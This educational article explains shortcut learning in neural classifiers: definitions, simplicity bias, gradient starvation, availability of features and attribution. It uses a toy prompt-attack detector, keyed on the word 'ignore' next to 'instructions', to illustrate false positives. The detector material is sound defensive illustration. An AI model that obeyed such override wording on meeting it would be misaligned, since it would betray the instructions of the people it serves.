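# Shortcut learning in neural classifiers: how a few strong features come to decide, and what that does to false positives and generalisation

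## What counts as a shortcut in a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, a medical classifier might sort chest X-rays by whether they show pneumonia. A neural classifier uses a neural network, a large formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on a collection of labelled examples until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of the input the network should use. The network may use the ones its developers had in mind, or something that merely went along with the labels in that collection, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. Relying on such a mark is an example of shortcut learning. The classifier can do very well in testing and then fail in a hospital that marks its X-rays differently.

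### From an input to a decision

A feature is any property of an input that a model can use, from a single word to an image texture. In the simplest neural classifier, which has no hidden layers, every feature xᵢ has one weight wᵢ, and the whole calculation takes two lines:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line is a weighted sum plus a constant b, the bias. Its result z is the logit, a raw score that can be any number. The second line is the sigmoid function, which converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5. A deep network first runs many layers, each building new features from the previous layer's, but its last step is usually the same weighted sum.

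Suppose a company runs a detector for prompt attacks, which are messages that try to make a language model disregard its instructions. The detector uses only two words. "Ignore" has a weight of 3, "instructions" has a weight of 1, and the bias is −2. A message with both words gets a logit of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, which is a probability of about 0.88. Without "ignore", the logit drops to −1 and the probability to about 0.27. The company picks a threshold, and the detector flags messages whose probability is above it. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the message with both words but not the other. At 0.9, it flags neither. The harmless message "You can ignore the instructions on the packet" also scores 0.88 because it contains both words.

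Now suppose the company checks the detector on 1,000 messages, 100 of them attacks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are attacks, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, 80 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all messages it gets right, is 93.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. Raising the threshold can't increase recall or the false positive rate, and it usually, but not always, increases precision.

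### Clever Hans and the 2020 definition

In the early 1900s a German horse, Clever Hans, seemed to do arithmetic. His owner asked a question and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He also needed a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans used this as his signal to stop.

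Hans had passed his exhibitions because he could always see a questioner who knew the answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) based the most widely used definition of a shortcut on the same situation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when the conditions change.

For the "standard test", developers normally shuffle their data and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so that both come from the same source. Such test data are in-distribution (many papers write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Data from a systematically different source are out-of-distribution, or "o.o.d." A rule that fits the training set but fails the in-distribution test has overfitted, meaning that it relies on accidental details of particular training examples. A shortcut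 passes the in-distribution test but fails on out-of-distribution data, while the intended rule works on both.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have worked on the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

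This is why a test set from the training source can't reveal whether a network uses a shortcut or the intended rule. If two rules give the same answer on every image from that source, they get the same score on any test set drawn from it, however large. Only an image on which the rules disagree, such as a star in the top left corner, can show which one the network uses. The network's architecture mattered as well as the data, since Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. Real datasets usually include a few images on which the rules disagree. But if 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and 95% of the other animals don't, a classifier that detects only grass still scores 95%, and that average makes it look like a good cow detector.

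### Concentrated, spurious, or failing

A decision that rests on very few features, a feature with a spurious link to the label, and a model's failure on new data can each occur without the other two. People often mistake any one of them for proof of a shortcut.

A decision can be concentrated on one feature without relying on a shortcut. A smoke alarm responds only to smoke, and this is sound because smoke is a core feature, meaning one that defines the task and should keep predicting the label when conditions change. A film-review classifier that relies heavily on the word "dreadful" is in much the same position.

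A classifier's reliance on a few features does not by itself show that it has learned a shortcut. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) trains the bare two-line network described above and looks for disproportionately large weights, on the principle that shortcuts are simple enough for such a network to exploit. But a strong core feature can be simple too, and would get a large weight for good reason. *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping* reports a model that predicts tumour subtypes mostly from two clinical markers, the hormone receptor PR and the growth-factor receptor HER2. The study takes this, in place of a "balanced integration of all predictors", as support for shortcut learning. Yet doctors measure both markers because they help to characterise these tumours, and a model has no reason to weigh all predictors evenly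 if some are better. The study also warns that the pattern may lead the model to predict two of the subtypes too often. That would be a fault, but a model can also make that mistake by giving legitimate evidence the wrong weight.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in a dataset but is not part of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, reserves the word "shortcut" for cases where a model bases its decisions on such a link. Its running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water, and they would do so even in a perfect sample of the world. A photographer's signature that appeared only on the waterbird pictures would be an accident of how someone collected them. Both links are spurious if the task is to judge the bird. But a classifier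 that uses only beaks, feet and plumage has no shortcut, even if its training data contained both links.

A model can use a spurious link that is spread across an image. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) mention in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* that X-ray scanners from different manufacturers leave slightly different signatures in their images, too diffuse for the human eye to see. If sicker patients tend to be scanned on one company's machines, a network can predict illness from the signature, which can't be cropped out like a watermark.

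A model can rely on a spurious correlation without failing. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the moon and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might still do fairly well as long as the moon is there. Something similar can happen by accident in benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* reports that ordinary training often performs best on many popular out-of-distribution tests, and attributes this to tests that never shift the spurious correlations in a harmful direction. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that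 a good overall score can hide failures in parts of the test data. So a model that passes an out-of-distribution test may still be relying on a shortcut that the test didn't disturb.

The most familiar case is a classifier that fails on new data but meets neither of the other two conditions for a shortcut. An overfitted network that has memorised its training images does badly on new ones without relying on any particular cue. A digit reader that uses the shape of the strokes, as intended, will also fail if a new camera blurs the strokes away.

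### The competing formal definitions

The field has no single formal definition of a shortcut, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They group existing definitions into out-of-distribution, causal and robustness definitions, and then add their own.

Under the out-of-distribution definition from 2020, a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails under a shift. This definition is easy to turn into a test, but it doesn't specify which shift. Grass, for example, is a good sign of a cow if the camera always stays in the pasture. Bell and Wang observe that no rule can hold up under every possible change, and that researchers rarely specify which changes they have in mind.

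Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state the same idea more precisely. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds none. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. In their experiment, models predicted a number rather than a category, namely how often one optimisation algorithm beats another on a given problem. The researchers stretched the problem's values in a way that preserved their order. Both algorithms use only the order, so the right answers stayed the same, but the model's R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching can't affect scored 0.45 both times. For algorithms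 that use the values themselves, the stretching changes the right answers too, and Tanaka and colleagues note that a drop may then just mean that the model failed to track the change.

The causal definition comes from Bellamy and colleagues, who draw the causes and effects behind a dataset as a diagram of arrows. A feature is a shortcut if at least one of the paths connecting it to the label in training is missing or different in deployment. Their example is a COVID-19 classifier trained on X-rays from four hospitals, some of which treat more COVID-19 patients than others. The hospitals' watermarks predict the disease in the training data but not in a fifth hospital that has no watermark. Li and colleagues summarise a shortcut as a feature whose correlation with the label is "non-causal", which is looser than the original definition. Lung opacity is an effect of COVID-19 rather than a cause,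 but Bellamy and colleagues count it as a sound feature because the connection holds in every hospital. A feature that does affect the outcome in training is still a shortcut if that effect is absent in deployment. Bellamy and colleagues admit that they have no quantitative measure of whether a connection is stable, and argue that only expert knowledge can supply that judgement.

The robustness definition counts a feature as a shortcut if it correlates with the label but tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can destroy that correlation. The definition goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which set out to explain why imperceptible changes to an image can flip a network's answer. With labels y of +1 or −1, the paper calls a feature f useful if it correlates with the label on average, E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive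 ρ. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each input, so that the average of the smallest achievable y·f(x+δ) is still positive. To show that features that are useful but not robust matter, the researchers altered each training image imperceptibly until an ordinary network took it for another class, say a dog for a cat, and then labelled it "cat". The new training set looked completely mislabelled to a human, but networks trained on it still did well on the original test set.

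Fragile features can be real, predictive patterns, as shortcuts are. But robustness seems to measure something other than whether a feature is a shortcut. A large hospital watermark, the field's standard example of a shortcut, could easily survive every invisible change to the pixels. Adversarial inputs also don't always depend on fragile, predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out those that exploit only blind spots in one particular set of weights.

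Li and colleagues define a shortcut relative to another feature, for a given model. Their example is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The test uses two sets of image pairs. Pairs in the first set differ in colour but share a digit class, while pairs in the second share a colour but differ in digit class. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both images the same answer and 0 if not, minus 1 if the true labels match. A model that uses only colour averages −1 on the first set and +1 on the second. The shortcut bias is half the gap between the two averages, which for this model is the maximum of 1. A model that uses only the digit averages 0 on both sets, so its bias is 0.

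Two theorems follow from this definition. The first is that a core feature, defined here as one that matches the true labels perfectly, can never be a shortcut relative to another feature. The second is that if a core feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it. The second result is a little too broad. If a model gets some members of each class right and some wrong, its own output, treated as a feature, counts as a shortcut, which makes ordinary error hard to distinguish from shortcut learning.

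Making two features conflict is still a useful test. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that should follow a spoken or written instruction but may instead follow a visual cue that always accompanied it in training. The test pairs the instruction for task A with the cue for task B and counts how often the robot attempts task B. A robot that tries task A and fails has not taken the shortcut, so it is not counted.

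Most researchers don't use any of these formal definitions. Bell and Wang reviewed what "spurious" meant in 287 machine learning papers. In 44% of them, a correlation was spurious because it doesn't generalise, in 36% because it isn't relevant to the task, in 28% because it is harmful, and in 18% because a human wouldn't use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 4% used the causal meaning that statisticians would recognise. Much of this depends on what the developer wanted. If the task in the bird example were to sort photographs by habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

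## Why does training let a few features win?

Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. Each step computes the loss, a measure of the network's errors on some training examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In this method, called gradient descent, the gradient determines the direction and size of each shift. If a network reaches a loss near zero with one feature, a second feature can barely lower the loss further, even if the second would have worked better in a new hospital.

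Most datasets contain several features that predict the label, so networks that rely on different features could all reach a low loss. Which network gradient descent finds depends on how well each feature predicts the label and how easily a network can use it. The simplest experiments use features that predict the label equally well.

### Features that predict equally well

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. The features differed only in simplicity, which the researchers defined by the decision boundary, the line dividing the two classes. For the simple feature, all positive examples had values above zero and all negative ones below, so one cut separated them. For a complex feature, the classes alternated in five or seven bands along the scale, so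 a classifier needed four or six cuts.

Researchers trained a network on a dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. They then shuffled the values of selected features between test examples, so that those features no longer carried any information about the label. They measured the effect with AUC, which scores how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling all 249 complex features left the AUC at 1.0, but shuffling the simple feature alone dropped it to 0.5, which shows that the network relied only on the simple feature.

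Neural networks tend to rely on simple features even when they can learn complex ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. When Shah and colleagues deleted the simple feature from their data, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy with the complex features. They also tested images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

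*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared more natural cues. Its set-up, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists watch which rule a person uses to sort cards. The training images showed simple objects on a black background. Their colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so any one of the four was enough for a perfect score. The test images combined the cues in new ways, so each answer showed which cue the network had used.

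All three architectures relied mainly on colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) followed colour almost every time. They scored 33.3% when graded on any other cue, which is chance with three classes. ResNet-20, a convolutional network, also made slight use of the other three cues. The cues ranked in much the same order across ten runs from different random weights. In photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age changed together, networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. No single cue explained all of their decisions, and the researchers suspect that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue.

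Scimeca and colleagues tested whether the order reflected simplicity by looking for the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels from each cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than the 273,000 in the largest network they tried. ResNet-20 had used the cues in the same order.

One explanation for why a few features win is a counting argument. Among all possible settings of a network's weights, far more produce simple rules than complicated ones, so a search from a random start is more likely to end at a simple rule. To test this, researchers took networks that already relied on one cue, disturbed the weights and trained them again. Networks disturbed far enough from a shape, size or orientation solution shifted towards colour, while those that began with colour returned to it even after large disturbances.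 Resistance to disturbance didn't fully match the networks' usual preferences, because shape solutions withstood larger disturbances than size solutions, although networks normally used size more than shape. The abundance of simple rules is also a leading explanation of why large networks generalise at all, so it isn't purely a defect.

### How a strong feature starves a weak one

The counting argument treats training as a search that might end anywhere. A second explanation follows the training steps themselves. It starts from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let z be the logit. The margin m = y·z is positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss on one example is

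loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

For a network without hidden layers, gradient descent then changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to

y · xᵢ · sigmoid(−m)

The last factor is the same for every weight. It equals the probability the network currently assigns to the wrong answer, and it scales how much the example changes the weights.

| Margin | Pull, sigmoid(−m) | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – |
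| 1 | 0.27 | about 2 times smaller |
| 3 | 0.047 | about 11 times smaller |
| 5 | 0.0067 | about 75 times smaller |
| 10 | 0.000045 | about 11,000 times smaller |

At the start of training the margin is 0, and each example pulls on the weights of all its features with a strength of 0.5. The weight of a strong feature grows fastest. Once that feature alone has raised an example's margin to 5, the pull has fallen to 0.0067, so the example pulls on the weights of its other features only about a 75th as hard as before.

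Suppose one feature always has the value 10y and another always has the value y, so both reveal the label perfectly. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes the first weight ten times as much as the second, so the first is always ten times as large. It also multiplies a value ten times as large, so the first feature contributes 100 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, the first feature supplies about 4.95 of it and the second about 0.05, although the second could have supplied all 5 on its own.

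*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for a version of this effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a fuller theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In one of their experiments, two classes of points formed interlocking crescents, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, just far enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard safeguards against overfitting and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

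Their formal definition compares finished networks. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and let z₂* be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Making feature 1 stronger makes the network respond less to feature 2. By the theorem, this happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger and the features are coupled, which roughly means that the same training examples contain both. If no example contained both, the network would learn each feature independently.

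The proof covers tasks with two classes and two weakly coupled features, and it assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. A "feature" in the theorem is a mathematical direction in the training data, which need not match anything a person would name, such as a colour. So the theorem explains how one pattern can suppress another, but a developer can't use it to predict whether learning to detect grass will keep a network from learning the shape of a cow. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can help if the strong feature stays reliable, because it keeps the network from learning weak patterns that might only be noise.

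Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for the hinge loss, so the effect doesn't depend on cross-entropy. Under the hinge loss, an example stops contributing to the gradient once its margin reaches a fixed value. Their network had one hidden layer and d inputs. The first input was simple, the second was a banded feature with three possible values, and the rest were noise. After training, the weights on the simple input were roughly √d times larger than those on the banded one, which had barely moved from their random starting values. Every example pushes the simple input's weights the same way, while the pushes on the banded input's weights go up in some examples and down in others, so they largely cancel before the network has learned to combine them.

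### Why longer training doesn't help

A pull of 0.0067 is small but not zero, so a neglected core feature might seem to need only more training time. Puli, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) by training a linear model for 50,000 passes through its data. Each example had 300 values. The first was a shortcut, +10 or −10, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The second was the label itself, a perfect core feature. The other 298 were random noise.

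The model got all 1,000 training examples right, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. Its accuracy was under 40%, worse than guessing, on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and on about 30% of the others.

When a linear model can separate the training classes perfectly, long training with gradient descent on cross-entropy leads towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This favours features with large values, because they need smaller weights. A margin of 1 from the core feature takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. The shortcut has values ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. The shortcut gets about 10% of the training examples wrong, and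 the model corrects these by memorising their noise. It can do this without disturbing the rest because, with many noise values, every example has a nearly unique pattern.

Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin solution than the core feature does if the shortcut fails on less than a tenth of the training examples and has a large enough scale, and there are enough noise values. The result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples, although shortcut learning is often blamed on networks having more. Puli and colleagues saw the same pattern in neural networks.

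In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a related theorem for networks with one hidden layer. It applies to data with one feature that can separate the classes with a single cut and any number of features that need a curved boundary. If the network is extremely wide, the features are independent of each other within each class, training converges, and some technical conditions hold, then the trained network depends only on the single-cut feature.

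Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped the assumption that a single straight boundary can separate the classes. If the weights start small, the influential hidden units line up along a few directions early in training, and adding more units doesn't add more directions. When the label depended on how two values combined, and neither value was enough alone, the bias grew stronger late in training. They suggest that networks stopped partway through training may carry more useful features to new tasks, and their experiments with images support this.

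### Predictivity against availability

Real features rarely predict equally well, and a network can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones predict better. Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes on data where a simple feature was right 95% of the time and complex features were right 100% of the time, searching over the learning settings for each size. All six reached only 94–95% accuracy on the test set, and scrambling the simple feature reduced them to chance. In this case, simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data.

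Training doesn't always let a few features dominate. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), a network favoured a low-level visual cue over a more abstract one when both were equally present. With false patterns added to the low-level cue, the network began to use the abstract one as well.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity. To vary the two separately, the researchers generated each example from two numbers, a potential shortcut z₁ and a core feature z₂. They drew z₁ from a normal distribution centred on y·μ₁ and z₂ from one centred on y·μ₂, both with a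 variance of 1, where y is the label.

The value of μ fixes the predictivity. With a μ of 1.28, the sign of the feature matches the label 90% of the time, and with 1.04 it matches 85% of the time. The researchers then multiplied each feature by an amplification a and mixed the two into a list of 100 input values:

x = a₁z₁u₁ + a₂z₂u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are random directions. Amplifying a feature increases its size in the input but adds no information about the label.

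Some use of the shortcut is justified, since it does carry information. If the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut is 85% predictive and their correlation within each class is 0.6, as in some of the experiments, the best possible classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure over-reliance. They run a trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of z₁ and z₂ and check how closely its decisions follow the sign of each. Reliance is the first agreement minus the second, on a scale from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (shortcut only). Then

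shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplification. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias increased with the number of layers when the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as amplified as the core feature. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear hidden units than in otherwise identical linear ones. A linear hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, while the most common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

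The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew each example as a circle and a square, used the colour of each shape to encode one of the two features, and varied the shapes' sizes. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object in front of them, which may be partly why they so often become shortcuts.

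The paper then proves that ReLU networks favour the more available feature while linear networks don't. It defines ζᵢ as the sensitivity of a network's output to a small change in the amplification of feature i. For a ReLU network, |ζ₁| − |ζ₂| has the same sign as

(a₁μ₁)² − (a₂μ₂)²

The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. If two features are equally predictive, it always relies more on the one with greater amplification. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, the network relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's.

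That figure calls for caution because the theorem relies on several approximations. It treats an extremely wide network with one hidden layer as kernel regression, a simpler kind of model. It also assumes that the examples of each class cluster tightly around their centre, and it replaces the formula for ReLU units with a quadratic curve. Even under these assumptions, the difference is faint. The sensitivities are derivatives, and the first eight orders are the same for both features, so the bias appears only in the ninth.

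Linear models escape the bias only under some conditions. This explains why the result for linear networks differs from that of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied heavily on an amplified shortcut. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments the two classes overlap, so no linear model can reach zero loss. The loss then has a single lowest point, and amplifying a feature doesn't change the decisions the model makes there. In Puli and colleagues' data the classes are perfectly separable, so countless settings of the weights reach a loss near zero, and the scale of the features determines which of them training approaches. The theorem doesn't settle whether linear models escape the bias in general, because it covers only whether changing an amplification alters the shape of the output. In its linear case, the change just multiplies the whole output by a constant.

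### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues also studied a more realistic case using Waterbirds, a benchmark of waterbird and landbird photographs. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label, varied how predictive the background was, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the birds. They then tested the model on images where the bird and background matched, such as a duck on a lake, and images where they conflicted, such as a duck in a forest.

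As the background became more predictive in training, the network's accuracy rose on the matching images and fell steeply on the conflicting ones. Accuracy changed far less for a Bayes-optimal classifier, which weighs each feature exactly as its statistics justify. If the two features err independently, a bird that is 99% predictive gives odds of 99 to 1, while a background that is 95% predictive gives odds of 19 to 1, so the optimal classifier should follow the bird whenever they conflict. The network's extra reliance on the background must therefore come from something other than predictivity.

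Hermann and colleagues attribute the network's reliance on the background to availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature, and tested this by making the background harder to use. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted. These tests are better evidence than the comparison with the optimal classifier alone, because that classifier is given the correct bird type and background, while a network has to extract both from pixels. Networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, showed the same pattern. So did a network that judged whether faces were "attractive", which relied too heavily on whether the person was smiling.

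### When a spurious feature loses

The paper's theorem supports the claim that when two features are equally predictive, the more available one has the advantage. Sometimes that is the core feature, so this claim is narrower than the paper's description of shortcut bias as an "inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures".

Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, showed this with images made of two halves. The bottom half was the core feature, and the top half was a spurious one that matched the label perfectly in training. They ranked the difficulty of each kind of image by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top half and measured how well the network did with the core feature alone.

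| Core feature | Spurious feature | Harder of the two | Accuracy with core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photographs | Spurious | 98.95% |
| Clothing | Digits | Core | 50.75% |
| Japanese characters | Photographs | Spurious | 98.30% |
| Japanese characters | Digits | Core | 50.48% |
| Digits | Photographs | Spurious | 99.5% |
| Digits | Characters, one class marked with a white patch | Core | 68.78% |

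When the spurious feature was harder to learn than the core feature, the network relied on the core feature and lost almost no accuracy. When the spurious feature was easier, accuracy usually fell to chance. The last row is less clear because its four runs gave very different results. The network used the digits as a shortcut when they were paired with clothing, but used the same digits properly as the core feature when they were paired with photographs.

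Murali and colleagues conclude that spurious features become shortcuts only if they are easier to learn than the core feature. But each half of their pictures predicted the label perfectly, so a model that had learned the easier half could not improve its accuracy by learning the harder one. Learning a harder spurious feature might still help if the core feature leaves some errors.

### When more data helps, and when it hurts

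Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this happens by treating training as a problem of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels for N images that they already have. You could send a rule for predicting the labels and then the information needed to correct its mistakes. The total cost in bits is

cost = length of the rule + N × average correction per label

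For a small dataset, a short rule gives the shortest total description of the data, even if it needs many corrections. As the dataset grows, the corrections add up, and a longer, more accurate rule gives a shorter total. This account assumes that a trained network ends up with whichever rule has the smallest combined length of rule and corrections.

Suppose a rule based on the background takes 100 bits, plus 0.5 bits of correction per label, and a rule based on the shape of the bird takes 1,100 bits, plus 0.1 per label. With 1,000 images, the background rule has the smaller total, at 600 bits compared with 1,200. With 5,000 images, the shape rule does, at 1,600 bits compared with 2,600. The totals are equal at 2,500 images, which is the difference in rule length (1,000 bits) divided by the difference in corrections (0.4 bits per label). If the background were more reliable and took only 0.2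 bits of correction per label, the totals wouldn't be equal until 10,000 images.

In the first case, the core feature is complex but more predictive than the shortcut, and more data removes the shortcut. In the second case, the core feature is fairly simple but imperfect, and a complicated spurious feature would improve the predictions. That improvement justifies a longer rule only when the dataset is large, so more data adds a shortcut. The safe range of dataset sizes may therefore have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

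Marty and colleagues tested both cases on handwritten digits, training networks to tell small digits from large ones. The simple shortcut was colour. The complicated one was a small watermark that depended on the image's source, and a network had to memorise a whole bank of patterns to use it. With watermarks, reliance on the digit peaked at medium dataset sizes, then fell as the network learned the watermarks. Larger banks delayed this switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

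The agreement is impressive, but the predictions rely on a good deal of information about the network. No one can calculate the length of a rule directly, so the researchers trained networks on each feature separately and added up the extra loss until each network had learned its feature. A "short" rule is therefore one that a network learns from few examples. The account predicts how features will compete once someone has measured how hard each one is to learn, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, while real networks blend several sets and shift between them gradually.

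### Low-frequency shortcuts in images

In photographs of textures, people hardly notice some of the most available features. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, as shading does, while high-frequency patterns carry fine detail such as the weave of a cloth. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on fine detail, including classifying tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces.

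Networks trained on these images relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies. On the ground surfaces, the single lowest component accounted for 28% of accuracy, and for 47% when Şirin and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their width. The higher frequencies were better evidence, since accuracy on data from the same source rose by up to 10% when the researchers removed the lowest ones from both the training and the test images. This extends Shah and colleagues' finding about a noisy simple feature from artificial data to real images. These low-frequency cues don't quite fit the 2020 definition of a shortcut, because they already hurt performance on the standard test.

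The result fits the idea of availability. Low frequencies hold most of the energy in an image, so their values are large, much like an amplified feature in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. After removing the low frequencies, Şirin and colleagues rescaled the images, which also increased the values of the fine detail.

On out-of-distribution data the gains reached 40%, but only on images with artificial fog. Fog is mostly a low-frequency pattern, so removing the low frequencies after adding the fog also removed much of it. Results were mixed under blur, which damages fine detail. The tests on photographs of animals and plants against unfamiliar backgrounds are more convincing. Accuracy there rose by 4% and 8% in the two cases that the paper highlights.

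The effect also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of everyday objects, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6%. On galaxy and satellite images, it lowered accuracy on images from the original source by about 1% but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3–7%.

Large pretrained models also varied. On the ground surfaces, removing the low frequencies improved DINOv2 by up to 1.5% on the original source. It did not help the much larger DINOv3, apparently because that model already used the finer detail, and it made CLIP, which learned from captioned images, much less accurate. On the tissue slides, removing the low frequencies raised a ResNet-50 trained from scratch from 84% to 88%. CONCH, a pretrained pathology model, reached 82%, and Hibou-L, another pathology model with more than ten times as many parameters as the ResNet-50, reached 90%.

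## How does attribution analysis show which features decide?

Training tends to favour a few features, but a developer still has to find out which ones a particular classifier uses. Attribution methods give each input feature a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to a single prediction.

Most of these methods score features by dividing among them the difference between the classifier's logit for an input and its logit for a baseline, which is an input that stands for "nothing there", such as an empty message. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), writes this difference as f(x) − f(x′), where f is the logit, x is the input, and x′ is the baseline. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to exactly this difference.

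### One false alarm, word by word

Take a prompt-attack detector without hidden layers. It has a bias of −3, a weight of 5 on "ignore", and a weight of 0.2 on each of five other words: "please", "my", "last", "email" and "thanks". Someone writes "Please ignore my last email, thanks". All six words are present, so the logit is

−3 + 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 3

That is a probability of 0.95, and the detector flags a harmless message.

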